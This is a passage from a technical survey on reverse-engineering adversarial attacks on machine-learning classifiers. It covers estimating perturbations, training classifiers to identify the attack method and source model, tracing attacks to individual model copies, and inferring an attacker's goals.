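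This prior is slightly too narrow because it leaves out the error in the defender's own weights. If the attacker trained on an equally large, independent dataset, the difference between the two models' weights has twice the prior's variance. For the income weight, the standard deviation should be about 0.14 instead of 0.1.

There is usually no such formula for non-linear models. SHERLOC+ instead penalises a candidate K for disagreeing with the defender's model on ordinary inputs. The disagreement is the average squared difference between the two models' outputs, and the defender should choose K to minimise

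Σᵢ ‖α_obs⁽ⁱ⁾ − α_opt(xᵢ; K)‖ + λ × disagreement(K)

Choi and colleagues' printed formula has the wrong sign on its first term. It maximises the mismatch minus λ times the disagreement, so if two candidates had equal disagreement and mismatches of 0.1 and 5, it would select the one with 5. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because their general formula minimises the mismatch and they say the search does too.

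The penalty and the attacks provide different information about K. Suppose everyone in the lender's data pays 30% of their income in tax. On honest applications, a model that uses only income gives the same outputs as one that uses only tax with a weight 3.3 times as large, so the penalty can't distinguish them. But an applicant who believes the first model would inflate their income, and one who believes the second would inflate their tax, so a single attack could show which model the attacker believes.

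The tables don't compare the scores for K with and without this prior, so it is hard to judge how much it helps. It should help most with attackers who trained on similar data. Like the March version's prior, it is much less suited to badly misinformed attackers.

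## Estimating the perturbation when the clean input is unknown

Choi and colleagues gave SHERLOC both the perturbations and the clean inputs. Many defenders have only the altered input, which is the sum of the two. If a loan applicant reports an income of 5, they may earn 3 and have added 2, or earn 5 and have added nothing. To split the sum, the defender has to assume something about honest inputs, attacks, or both. Any error in the estimated perturbation causes an equal and opposite error in the estimated clean input.

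Most work on this problem concerns images, partly because defenders have plenty of honest images to learn from.

### Training a denoiser

A denoiser is a neural network that takes a corrupted image and returns a cleaner one. In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) trained one on pairs of altered and clean images. If x′ is the altered image and x̂ is the denoiser's output, the estimated perturbation is α̂ = x′ − x̂.

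A denoiser trained to make x̂ match the clean image x pixel by pixel can remove most of an attack's perturbation and still leave enough to cause the error, because the perturbation does far more damage than random noise of the same size. When Gong and colleagues trained a denoiser this way, the model gave the restored image the same label as the clean one only 42.8% of the time. For example, suppose a model labels an image correctly if its score is above 0, the clean image scores 1, and the perturbation lowers the score by 3. A denoiser that removes 60% of the perturbation raises the score from −2 to only −0.2, so the model still mislabels the image.

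Gong and colleagues therefore added two terms to the training loss. For each pair of images, it is

‖x̂ − x‖₁ + λ[CE(f(x̂), f(x)) + CE(f(x + α̂), f(x′))]

Here f is an image classifier the defender already has, and CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another.

- The first term is the pixel error.
- The second penalises the denoiser if f treats the restored image differently from the clean one.
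- The third adds the estimated perturbation to the clean image and penalises the denoiser if the result doesn't fool f in the same way as the real attack.

They set λ to 0.025. They also cropped and padded the training images and pasted patches of one into another, leaving transformed pairs out of the two prediction terms if the transformation had changed f's labels. The training set had 37,500 altered photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, made with three attack methods against five networks. On 28,000 further attacks of the same kinds, the results were:

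| Training objective | Pixel error | Restored image keeps the clean label | Estimated perturbation reproduces the altered label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error only | 9.3 | 42.8% | 72.0% |
| Pixel error and clean predictions | 19.2 | 86.6% | 72.5% |
| All three terms | 13.0 | 85.7% | 80.4% |

The full loss doubles the share of correctly restored labels but increases the pixel error. This is fine for someone who wants the right label, but less suitable for reverse optimisation, which compares perturbations number by number. In a separate test on projected gradient descent attacks, the perturbations had an average length of 20.6 and the estimates had an average error of 11.7, or 57% of that length. Guessing that there was no perturbation would have given an error of 100%.

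Gong and colleagues also tested the denoiser on attacks that it had not seen in training:

| Attack | Pixel error | Restored image keeps the clean label | Estimated perturbation reproduces the altered label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks | 8.8 | 94.6% | 88.4% |
| Feature attack, which imitates another image's internal representation | 8.0 | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| Wasserstein attack, which limits how far brightness moves between pixels | 11.7 | 97.5% | 37.5% |
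| Adaptive attack, by someone who knows the denoiser | 12.2 | 36.3% | 57.1% |

The Wasserstein result is the most worrying for a defender who wants to infer C. The attacker faced a different kind of limit from those in the training set. The denoiser restored the right label almost every time, but its estimate of the perturbation usually didn't have the same effect as the real one. A defender who checked only the restored labels would think the estimate was excellent.

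Later work on identifying the source model uses an estimator of this kind as a first step.

### Combining clean examples and known attacks

*Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2022) uses stored examples instead of a trained denoiser. It represents the altered image as a combination of clean training images plus a combination of perturbations that the defender computed in advance.

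Let the columns of the matrix Sᵢ be clean images of class i, and let the columns of Aᵢⱼ be the perturbations that attack type j produces on images of that class. The defender chooses coefficients sᵢ and aᵢⱼ to

minimise Σᵢ ‖sᵢ‖ + Σᵢⱼ ‖aᵢⱼ‖, subject to x′ = Σᵢ Sᵢsᵢ + Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼaᵢⱼ

Adding up the lengths of the coefficient vectors, without squaring them, favours explanations that use few classes and few attack types. Ideally only one sᵢ and one aᵢⱼ are nonzero. The nonzero sᵢ gives the original class, the nonzero aᵢⱼ gives the attack type, and Aᵢⱼaᵢⱼ is the estimated perturbation. In practice, Thaker and colleagues allow a small misfit between the two sides of the equation.

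Suppose images have three pixels. Clean images of class A are multiples of (1, 0, 0), and those of class B are multiples of (0, 1, 0). The known attack on class A changes an image along (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the one on class B along (−0.6, 0, 0.8). The defender receives (5, 0.6, 0.8). This equals 5 units of class A plus 1 unit of the attack on class A, and these coefficients sum to 6. It also equals 5.6 units of class A plus 0.6 units of class B plus 1 unit of the attack on class B, but those coefficients sum to 7.2. The search picks the combination with the smaller sum and returns (0, 0.6, 0.8) as the perturbation.

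The method works only if attacks on new images resemble combinations of attacks on stored ones. Thaker and colleagues argue that this holds for ReLU networks, which behave like a linear model within each of many regions of the input space. Inside one region, the gradients for all images lie in the same low-dimensional space, so stored gradients can often be combined to give a new one. The argument applies best to attacks that follow the gradient directly. It applies less well to the fast gradient sign method, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, because signs don't combine the way gradients do.

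#### When recovery is guaranteed

Thaker and colleagues prove that the search finds the right class and attack type for every possible mixture of the two if and only if the lowest objective value achievable with the right blocks is always smaller than the lowest achievable with the wrong blocks. They assume that no nonzero image is both a combination of clean images from the right class and a combination of perturbations from the right attack. Under that assumption, once the search has found the right blocks, the altered image can be split between them in only one way, so an exact fit also gives the exact perturbation.

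Checking every mixture directly is impossible, so they also prove a sufficient condition based on angles:

γ < θ

The right class and attack can together produce a set of directions. The covering radius, γ, is roughly the largest angle between any of these directions and the nearest stored example from the right blocks. The other angle, θ, is roughly the smallest angle between any of these directions and an example from the wrong blocks. Both use a version of angle adapted to blocks. The condition holds if the right examples are well spread out and the wrong ones are far from these directions. Another theorem requires the comparison with the wrong blocks only at a much smaller set of points.

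#### Results on faces and digits

The first experiment used photographs of 38 people's faces under varied lighting, which suit the method because images of one face lie close to a low-dimensional space. Attacks cut a neural network's accuracy from 96.3% to an average of 24.3%. The sparse method correctly identified the person in 96.3% of the attacked images. It was much less accurate at identifying whether the attacker had limited the change per pixel, the overall length of the change or the total change, averaging 55.7%, where guessing would give 33%.

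On handwritten digits, the method found the right class for 82.8% of the attacked images, compared with 73.6% for the best adversarially trained network tested. It identified the type of limit 51.9% of the time overall, with 73.2% accuracy for per-pixel limits but only 36.6% for limits on the total change, barely better than guessing. When three attack methods were missing from the stored examples, the method still found the right class 82.9% of the time. A simpler version that ignored the attack was right 79.1% of the time, so the stored perturbations didn't help much with unfamiliar attacks.

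### Later methods

Most image collections are less orderly than those faces. *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) replaces the combinations of clean images with a generative network, so the clean image can be anything the network can produce. The paper also proves that the search error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step.

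All these methods assume that the attacker adds a small number to each pixel, but the phishing attackers described earlier cropped, masked and blurred their images. Blurring can also be written as an added perturbation, but that perturbation is often so large that the blurred image could have come from clean images of several classes.

Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, estimate the parameters of the change instead, such as the shape of the blur or the position and contents of a patch. If ε stands for those parameters, they look for the x and ε that maximise

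log p(x) + log p(ε) + log p(x′ | x, ε)

The first term measures how plausible the clean image is under a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The second measures how plausible the parameters are, and the third measures how well the clean image and parameters together reproduce the altered image. This closely resembles the March version of reverse optimisation, with the clean image as an extra unknown. A classifier correctly classified 70.8% of attacked traffic signs after this treatment, compared with 43.2% after ordinary purification, which assumes added noise.

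ε is more useful for attacker inference than a list of pixel changes, because it describes what the attacker did in terms close to C. But the defender has to know in advance whether the attacker used blur, a patch or a distortion. Classification accuracy also doesn't show whether the estimated ε was right.

### Recovering only the original class

Finding the original class is easier than finding the perturbation. In *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022) guessed the original class from the wrong class alone. They recorded which original classes past attacks had turned into each wrong class, then chose the most likely one. For fast gradient attacks on handwritten digits, the guess was right 40% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

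This works because an attack that aims for any error usually moves the image into a class similar to the original. In a test with 365 scene classes, one such attack moved images into the model's second most likely class about two-thirds of the time. The correct original class was among the top five guesses for 44% of images. When the attacker chose target classes at random, this top-five rate fell to 1.4%, no better than chance.

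*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) gets much better results by attacking the altered image again. The method pushes the image in the direction that lowers the model's confidence in its current label until the label changes. Many attackers stop soon after crossing into the wrong class, so a small push often returns the image to its original class. Across seven attack methods and three sets of images, this recovered the original class at least 91% of the time when the attacker wanted any error. It often failed when a one-step attack had pushed the image towards an unlikely class, and succeeded only 12% to 17% of the time when that target was the fifth most likely class. The defender needs to detect the attack first, because the method changes the label of any image it receives.

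A second push can restore an attacked image's true class, but it is a poor estimate of the perturbation. For one iterative attack on small photographs, the second push was about 0.3% of the perturbation's size. For an attack that changed a few pixels of larger photographs, it was almost perpendicular to the perturbation, yet it restored the true class at least 98% of the time. Gong and colleagues found a similar problem when they used projected gradient descent to push attacked images back to their true class. This restored the right label in up to 99.8% of cases but left the images further from the clean ones than before.

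### How errors change the inferred attacker

When an attacker moves every feature to its limit, an error in the estimated change becomes an equal error in the inferred limit. If the applicant overstated their income by 2 and the lender estimates 2.6, the inferred limit is 0.6 too high.

Errors matter more when the defender assumes one limit for all features and infers it from the largest change. Suppose an attacker moves each of 1,000 pixels by exactly 0.03, and the estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.017, or 57% of the change, as in Gong and colleagues' test. The largest estimated change will be about 0.085, nearly three times the true limit. The median absolute change will be close to 0.03, so it is a better choice here, but it would fail if the attacker had left most pixels unchanged. Starting from the largest observed change, as suggested earlier,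 is sensible only if the defender observes the changes accurately.

The inferred beliefs are less sensitive to these errors in this example. They depend only on the sign of each change in the two-class logistic model, and errors of this size would reverse only about 4% of the signs.

For linear attackers with a quadratic limit, the result depends on the perturbation's direction. In the running example, an estimate of (0.851, 0.526) instead of (0.894, 0.447) is off by 0.09 but raises the inferred off-diagonal entry of W from 2 to 3. The same error would distort C or K if the defender were inferring one of those instead. Errors also affect the inferred budget. With C equal to the identity matrix and errors at right angles to the perturbation, an error of 57% makes the budget about 15% too large. A denoiser that removes only part of the perturbation would make the inferred budget too small.

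A non-linear model adds another source of error, because the search computes each candidate's best attack at the estimated clean input. If the model's score is the product of two features, the weight on each feature is the value of the other. An error in one feature's clean value therefore changes the estimated gain from altering the other, and the attack computed for the true attacker may no longer match the observed one.

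If the estimation errors are Gaussian and unrelated to the attacker's mistakes, the defender can add their variance to σ² in the March formula, which gives the prior more influence. Averaging over many attacks also helps against a linear attacker. Neither remedy corrects for a denoiser that makes the same kind of mistake on every image.

The estimators' assumptions about the attacker probably cause mistakes of that kind. Thaker and colleagues build their stored perturbations by attacking the defender's network, and Gong and colleagues train their denoiser to produce perturbations that fool a classifier of the defender's choice. If the attacker used a very different source model, the estimated perturbation may be biased towards one that works against the defender's model. A defender using reverse optimisation would then conclude that the attacker knew the model well, partly because that assumption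 was built into the estimator.

### When the defender has the clean input

Some defenders don't need to estimate the perturbation because they can get the clean input from another source. They may have archived copies of files from before the tampering, or a log of what a sensor recorded before the data passed through a compromised system. A lender can compare an applicant's stated income with tax records. If an attacker started from a published photograph, the defender may be able to find the original online.

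Repeated measurements can also help if the attacker altered only some of them. If honest readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of s, subtracting one honest reading from an altered one estimates the perturbation with an error of about 1.4s. Subtracting the average of ten honest readings instead reduces the error to 1.05s. That may be good enough for a large change to a price or a meter reading, but it is less useful for faint changes to a photograph, since the differences in lighting and angle between two pictures of the same road sign are usually larger than the attacker's perturbation.

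Some attacks have no clean input. A spammer who writes an email from scratch to get past a filter never produces an unaltered version. The defender can compare the email with others from the same campaign, but has to choose which of them to treat as the original.

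## Training classifiers to read the attack method and source model

Reverse optimisation needs a fairly accurate estimate of the perturbation because it compares attacks number by number, but a trained classifier can work with a rougher one. The defender generates thousands of attacks, records the settings used for each, and trains the classifier to predict those settings from the attack. When a real attack arrives, the classifier assigns it the settings of the training attacks it most resembles.

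The settings are usually the attack method, the size limit and the source model. The size limit is part of the attacker's capability, and the source model reflects their knowledge, or is at least their best substitute for the defender's model. The method is indirect evidence about access. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses a model's gradients, so an attacker who used it probably had full access to some model, perhaps one they trained themselves. A method that only needs queries is weaker evidence about access, because an attacker with full access can use it too.

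The attack method isn't part of the attacker's knowledge, capability or objective. Cinà and colleagues' benchmark showed that attackers who share all three can still produce different perturbations if they use different software. These differences are noise for reverse optimisation, but a classifier can learn to recognise them.

*Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) examined whether a defender could identify the attack method, the model and the settings from one altered input. *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021) showed that at least the method can be identified, and that different methods concentrate on different parts of the image and the network. DARPA funded some of the early work, such as *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Goebel, Bunk and colleagues,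 2021). *PRAT* (Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a collection of more than 180,000 altered images, made with 13 methods, for training attribution classifiers.

### Identifying the method and size limit

Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, trained an image network to sort attacks into 17 classes. Sixteen of these were combinations of an attack and a size limit. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), PGD with a limit on each pixel, PGD with a limit on overall length, and Square Attack, a query method that searches at random for changes that help. The last class was an attack that puts a conspicuous patch on the image. All the attacks were against one undefended network, and the classifier was tested on new images:

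| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True perturbation | 99.4% |
| Perturbation estimated with JPEG compression | 85.05% |
| Perturbation estimated with compressed sensing | 55.39% |
| Altered image | 54.84% |

Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. To make the JPEG estimate, Nicholson and Emanuele compressed the altered image and subtracted the result from the uncompressed version. JPEG discards fine detail that people hardly notice, including much of the perturbation. Compressed sensing instead reconstructs the image from a random subset of its pixels.

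JPEG also discards some of the real image, so the difference is only a crude estimate of the perturbation. This doesn't seem to matter much for classification, since accuracy fell only to 84.49% when Nicholson and Emanuele tried a compression setting that discards far more of the image. The classifier needs an estimate that differs consistently from one attack to the next, even if most of its values are wrong. Reverse optimisation, however, would attribute every wrong value to the attacker.

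Smaller perturbations were harder to classify. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four smaller, closely spaced limits for the version of PGD that restricts a perturbation's overall length, accuracy fell from 85.05% to 72.11% with JPEG estimates of the perturbations, but was still 97.18% with the true perturbations. Some of these errors are harmless. If an attacker's limit was 0.3 and the classifier predicts 0.4, the defender has learned roughly what the attacker could do, but the prediction still counts as an error.

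Nicholson and Emanuele also checked whether the classifier could have used a shortcut. The amount of image damage didn't differ clearly between attacks, and two quite different attacks tended to push images of the same class into the same wrong class. So the classifier was probably recognising the perturbations themselves.

### Why a limit on each pixel leaves a clearer trace

Guo, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, added the source model to the list of labels. They used three attack methods, five source models and 20 settings per method, which makes 300 combinations, and trained a single classifier to choose among them. The average accuracy for each method was:

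| Method | Handwritten digits | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.85% | 94.15% |
| PGD | 80.90% | 63.45% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 12.70% | 26.05% |

For FGSM and PGD, the setting was the largest permitted change to a pixel, ε. FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly ε. This is especially obvious on handwritten digits, where the background is black, so any background pixel that the attack brightens has a value of ε. PGD takes smaller steps that can partly cancel out, so some pixels change by ε and others change by less.

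The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed size limit. It looks for the smallest perturbation that works, by minimising

size of the perturbation + e × penalty

where e is a constant, and the penalty stops falling once the wrong class leads every other class by a chosen margin, called the confidence. Guo and colleagues varied the confidence from 5 to 100. A higher confidence requires a larger perturbation, but so does an image that the source model classifies correctly by a wide margin. Suppose each unit of perturbation shifts the lead by 1. If the correct class leads by 5 and the confidence is 20, the attacker needs a perturbation of size 25. If the correct class leads by 15 and the confidence is 10, they also need 25. The size alone therefore doesn't reveal the setting.

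Nearly all of the errors on Carlini-Wagner attacks were about the confidence setting. In an easier test that used only the method and source model as labels, accuracy on these attacks was 99.8% for digits and 98% for photographs. A defender who has the source model could probably estimate the confidence without a classifier, by running the altered image through that model and measuring how far the wrong class's score exceeds the next highest.

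### Predicting several settings separately

If every combination of attack method, source model and attack setting has its own label, the number of classes grows quickly. Five methods, eight source models and 20 settings would make 800. Guo and colleagues' multi-task model has three outputs that share most of the network, one each for the method, the source model and the setting, which it predicts as a number. A second component, trained on pairs of clean and altered images, estimates how the perturbation changed the image's internal representation. The output for the setting also uses the predicted method, because a value of 20 means a pixel change of 20/255 for PGD but a confidence of 20 for Carlini-Wagner.

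The three prediction errors are on different scales, so simply adding them up could let one dominate. Guo and colleagues minimise

L₁/(2σ₁²) + L₂/σ₂² + L₃/σ₃² + log σ₁ + log σ₂ + log σ₃

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the errors for the setting, method and source model. The network learns the three σ values during training. A larger σ gives a noisy task less weight, and the logarithms stop the network from ignoring every task by making all the σ values enormous. In a version of the model for digits, changing from a plain sum to this formula raised accuracy on the source model from 84.72% to 97.84%.

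On photographs, the full model identified the attack method 99.78% of the time and the source model 97.84% of the time. Its root-mean-square error on the attack's setting was 6.79, with ε measured in units of 1/255. Three separate networks of the same type, one for each task, identified the method 98.68% of the time and the source model 94.72% of the time, with an error of 7.33 on the setting. Sharing one model is therefore slightly more accurate, and it also takes less computation.

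The error of 6.79 is much better than the 300-class results suggest. Always choosing the middle setting for each method would give an error of about 50. Even if the whole error came from Carlini-Wagner attacks, the typical error on their confidence setting, which ranges from 5 to 100, would be about 12. The single classifier probably often chose a setting close to the right one, but these near misses were scored as wrong.

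The result is less impressive for realistic attacks. Guo and colleagues used values of ε from 10/255 to 200/255, and a change of 200/255 could turn a black pixel almost white. Nicholson and Emanuele's per-pixel limits were at most 8/255. An error of nearly 7/255 would make the estimate almost useless for perturbations that small, although the error may also be smaller for them.

Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the single classifier's accuracy depends more on the mix of attack methods than on the number of combinations, although they attribute its low accuracy to the growing number of combinations. Accuracy on photographs was 48.04% across the 120 combinations that involved only PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks on three source models. It was higher, at 61.22%, across all 300 combinations because the larger test included FGSM, which is easy to identify.

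### Inferring the design of the source model

Guo and colleagues' classifier chooses among five particular source models. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, tried to infer how the source model was built. They call this model parsing, and "victim model" is their term for the source model. They trained 135 image classifiers, one for every combination of four characteristics:

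- the architecture, or overall arrangement of layers (five types);
- the kernel size, which is the width in pixels of the small window that each filter examines (3, 5 or 7);
- the activation function, the non-linear step after each layer (ReLU, tanh or ELU);
- the weight sparsity, the share of weights set to zero (0%, 37.5% or 62.5%).

They then attacked these models with seven methods and trained a parsing network to predict the characteristics from the perturbations. The network is small, with four convolutional layers and about 150,000 parameters. The layers feed four outputs, one for each characteristic, and training minimises the sum of their errors.

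When the defender has only the altered image, Yao and colleagues first estimate the perturbation with a denoising network. They train this network to reproduce the true perturbation, then train it together with the parsing network to minimise the average error per pixel plus the parsing errors. The denoising network therefore learns to preserve details that help identify the source model, even if this makes its estimate slightly less accurate overall.

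The table gives the average accuracy for kernel size, activation function and sparsity, with attacks on one architecture. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Attack | Altered image | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.80% | 94.15% | 96.89% |
| PGD, limit per pixel | 66.62% | 83.20% | 95.07% |
| PGD, limit on overall length | 53.42% | 82.58% | 99.64% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 35.42% | 64.46% | 96.66% |
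| NES, which estimates gradients from queries | 40.80% | 58.85% | 83.33% |
| Square, limit per pixel | 38.92% | 44.14% | 44.37% |

A Carlini-Wagner perturbation contains plenty of information about the source model, but the perturbation is so faint that the parsing network needs a good estimate of it to use much of that information. For Square attacks, the true perturbation is barely more useful than the estimated one, because the attacker picks changes at random and uses the source model only to decide which to keep. The attacker's access therefore affects what a defender can learn about K, since attackers with full access tend to leave much more evidence of their source model than those who can only send queries.

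When Yao and colleagues included all five architectures, the network identified all four characteristics at once for 73.11% of PGD attacks with a per-pixel limit when given the true perturbations, and for 46.05% when given estimated ones. Guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. Sparsity was the hardest characteristic to identify.

Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in accuracy between identifying the attack method and the source model for speech in *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*. Their classifiers identified which of eight attack types was used with 86.48% accuracy, and which of four source models with 72.28% accuracy.

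#### A link with transfer

Yao and colleagues also tested whether attacks on one of 27 models with the same architecture would fool the others. Attacks transferred easily between models that differed only in sparsity, and the parsing network often confused those models. Attacks on ReLU models transferred poorly to models with tanh or ELU, and the parsing network rarely confused them. Both results occur because attacks on models with similar gradients produce similar perturbations, which work on either model and are hard to trace to one of them.

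This makes the confusion less serious for a defender who wants to know which of their models are at risk. That defender can treat two source models as equivalent if they produce nearly the same attacks. The confusion would matter more to an investigator trying to find out which model the attacker had downloaded.

Adversarially trained models were also harder to parse. Yao and colleagues suggest that this is because these models have smaller gradients, but that can't be the whole explanation, since FGSM ignores gradient size. The gradients of such models may also be more alike.

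#### Designs or individual models?

The test attacks used new images but were generated against the same 135 models as the training attacks. Each combination of characteristics had only one trained model, so the parsing network may have learned to recognise individual models instead of characteristics such as a kernel size of 5. One could check this by retraining each design from different random starting weights and testing the parsing network on attacks against the new models.

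Two results give some reason to worry about this. When Yao and colleagues trained the parsing network on attacks against one architecture and tested it on attacks against another, accuracy fell quickly, even though the other three characteristics took the same values. Random starting weights can also make a large difference to an attack. In *Sitatapatra*, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained two networks with the same design from different starting weights. A weak FGSM attack computed on the first network reduced that network's accuracy from 91% to 18%, but the second network still classified 50% of the altered images correctly.

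### Tracing an attack to one customer's copy

A company that sells a model can use these individual differences by giving each customer a slightly different copy. If the copies were identical, an attacker could buy one, develop an attack on it and use that attack against every other customer. With different copies, the attack may fail on the others. The company may also be able to tell from the attack whose copy the attacker used, which cryptographers call traitor tracing.

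Shumailov and colleagues give each copy a secret key that restricts its activations, the numbers passed between layers. A key is a polynomial with a threshold, such as

2x² + 3x + 5 < 6

Training penalizes the network whenever an activation x breaks this rule on ordinary data. Activations can't be negative here, so this key in effect sets an upper limit of about 0.28. Networks trained with different limits learn different weights, and each copy also scales its internal signals by random amounts derived from the key.

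To test tracing, they trained a simple classifier on 5,000 attacked images from four copies and tested it on another 10,000. With FGSM attacks, it identified the right copy 72% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For each of the two copies with distinctive keys, about 90% of the attacks the classifier attributed to that copy came from it. The classifier often confused the other two copies with each other. Their keys were the one above and 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6, which sets a ceiling of about 0.22, and only 53% and 56% of the attributions to those copies were correct.

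Accuracy fell to 40% when the attacks were a mixture of FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. Attributions to the two distinctive copies were still correct 81% and 85% of the time, but the classifier missed more than 70% of the attacks that came from those copies. Seven out of ten attributions to one of the other copies were wrong. Attributions this unreliable would be a poor basis for accusing a customer, whose device might also have been stolen. Shumailov and colleagues also think it impractical to train a separate copy for every cheap device. A manufacturer might use a few dozen copies, so a successful trace would point to a batch of devices instead of a single owner.

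Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, avoid training each copy separately by modifying a finished model. One of their methods adds steep artificial bumps and holes to each copy's outputs, in different places for each buyer. An attacker searching for a weak point tends to find one of these instead of a natural weakness that all the copies share. In a test on traffic signs, 0.5% of attacks found on one copy worked on another, compared with 6.5% when the seller trained the copies separately. The method was meant to stop attacks from spreading, but a perturbation aimed at one buyer's artificial weak point should also be easier to trace. Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) report in *Adaptive Attractors* that Fang and colleagues have developed a tracing method for this setting, which gives attacks on each copy different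 characteristics.

Buyers can partly defeat this tracing by working together. If several of them search for an attack that fools all their copies at once, they are more likely to find a weakness that the copies share with the original model. An attack on a shared weakness may not carry any single buyer's mark, which would make it harder to trace. Zhang, Fang and Chang found that with the original method, the attack's success rate against another buyer's copy rises roughly in proportion to the number of copies combined. They keep the rate to around 15% by varying the strength of the artificial weak points.

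### Attacks outside the training set

All these classifiers are most accurate on attacks like those they trained on. Yao and colleagues trained the parsing network on one attack method at a time and tested it on the others. It performed best on similar methods, such as FGSM after training on PGD with a per-pixel limit. Training on four methods together improved results on every method except Square. Small changes in settings lowered accuracy much less than a change of method did. When the number of PGD steps differed between training and testing, accuracy stayed above 93%.

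Most of these classifiers also have no "none of these" label. Their scores for the known labels must add up to 100%, so an unfamiliar attack always gets a known label, sometimes with a high score. The label can be wrong even when the defender has correctly detected the attack. Joshi and colleagues' detector, which only separates attacked recordings from clean ones, was almost as good on unfamiliar attack types as on familiar ones.

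Recent work has mostly extended attack classifiers to new kinds of data. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports 97% accuracy on eight types of attack against network intrusion detection systems, but warns that this figure doesn't apply to new methods.

One response is to predict less detail. *ReLATE+* (2025), which deals with time-series data, sorts attacks into two broad groups: gradient methods such as FGSM, and methods that search for the decision boundary or change only a few values. A new method may well resemble one of the groups, but the label gives less information about the attacker. For example, the second group includes both DeepFool, which uses gradients, and Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's decisions, so the label doesn't show what access the attacker had. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*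 (2022) tests only whether an attack resembles PGD. This allows for attacks that don't, but a negative result doesn't suggest which method the attacker used instead.

Work on identifying image generators has gone further. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) describes a classifier that can reject images from unknown generators, group them by source and learn to recognize a new generator from a few examples. Defenders would want the same abilities for attacks, especially grouping, because several unexplained attacks with a common source would be worth investigating even if the method were unidentified. But the technique may not work as well on attacks, because a generator produces the whole image, while an attacker makes only a faint change to an existing one.

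Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of attacks. With estimated perturbations, Yao and colleagues got an average accuracy of about 83% for PGD and 44% for Square. If 80% of real attackers used Square and the rest used PGD, overall accuracy would be about 52%.

### Classifiers and reverse optimisation

A classifier can't distinguish between attackers who make the same attack. In the running example, an unusual objective, an unusual capability and a mistaken belief all led to the attack (0.894, 0.447). Suppose the defender's training set includes only the attacker with the unusual objective, along with others who make different attacks. The classifier could score 100% in testing, but it would then attribute this attack to an unusual objective whichever of the three attackers made it. If the training set included all three equally often, no classifier could identify the right one more than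 a third of the time. High accuracy therefore depends partly on which attackers the defender left out.

Reverse optimisation works without labelled attacks, and its search can cover attackers the defender never thought to simulate. But Choi and colleagues' version requires the right general form and an attacker whose attack is close to the best possible. A classifier, by contrast, can learn to recognise a badly configured tool if the defender has trained it on attacks with the same mistake.

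Yao and colleagues had to train 135 models and attack them all before their network could parse an attack, but the trained network analyses each new one almost instantly. Reverse optimisation can start with the first attack without this preparation, but may take hundreds of thousands of gradient steps for each attack.

If the true attacker doesn't fit the form assumed in reverse optimisation, the defender can sometimes detect this because even the best candidate matches the observed attack poorly. This check fails for a single attack on a linear model. Suppose the attacker had a limit on each feature, but the defender assumes a limit on overall length. By the non-identifiability theorem, some belief makes the observed attack optimal under the wrong limit too, so the search can match the attack perfectly and still return the wrong belief.

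A defender could reduce this risk by running a classifier first. If it identifies the method as PGD with a per-pixel limit, the defender can use that kind of limit in the reverse optimisation. If it also identifies the source model's design, the defender can train a model of that design and centre the prior for K on it instead of on their own model. The search could then estimate details the labels leave out, such as a different limit for each feature. A wrong label would still misdirect the search, so it would be sensible to repeat it with the second most likely label and compare how well the two candidates match the observed attack.

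## Inferring what the attacker wants

Knowing an attacker's software, source model and size limit doesn't reveal their aim. The simplest way to infer it is to assume they wanted the class the model predicted after the attack.

This rule fails when an attack falls short. An attacker who wants the model to classify a cat as a truck may only get it to output "dog". The rule also fails when the attacker wants any error, because the output is then the easiest wrong class to reach, which is usually similar to the original.

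Several attacks by the same person are more informative than one. If the model labels cats, ships and frogs all as trucks, the attacker probably wants the label "truck". If it labels cats as dogs and trucks as cars, the attacker probably wants any error. But some attackers may prefer small mistakes because large ones attract attention, and their results would look much like the second case.

### Utility matrices

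*Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) describes an attacker's aims with a utility matrix. The matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each class the model might output, and each entry is what the attacker gains when the model outputs the column's class for an input from the row's class. For an attacker who wants any error, every entry is 1 except on the diagonal, where the two classes are the same. For a seller who wants a marketplace to overestimate the value of their goods, an entry is 1 only where the output class is more expensive than the true one.

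Ehrenberg and colleagues tested whether a defender could infer this matrix from past attacks on a classifier of small photographs with ten classes. Each simulated attacker had one, two or three randomly chosen targets for each true class. The defender estimated the target of each attack in one of two ways:

- From the prediction, by taking the model's output as the target.
- From the perturbation, by computing an attack on the same clean image towards each class and choosing the class whose perturbation was closest to the observed one. This is a small reverse optimisation in which only the target is unknown.

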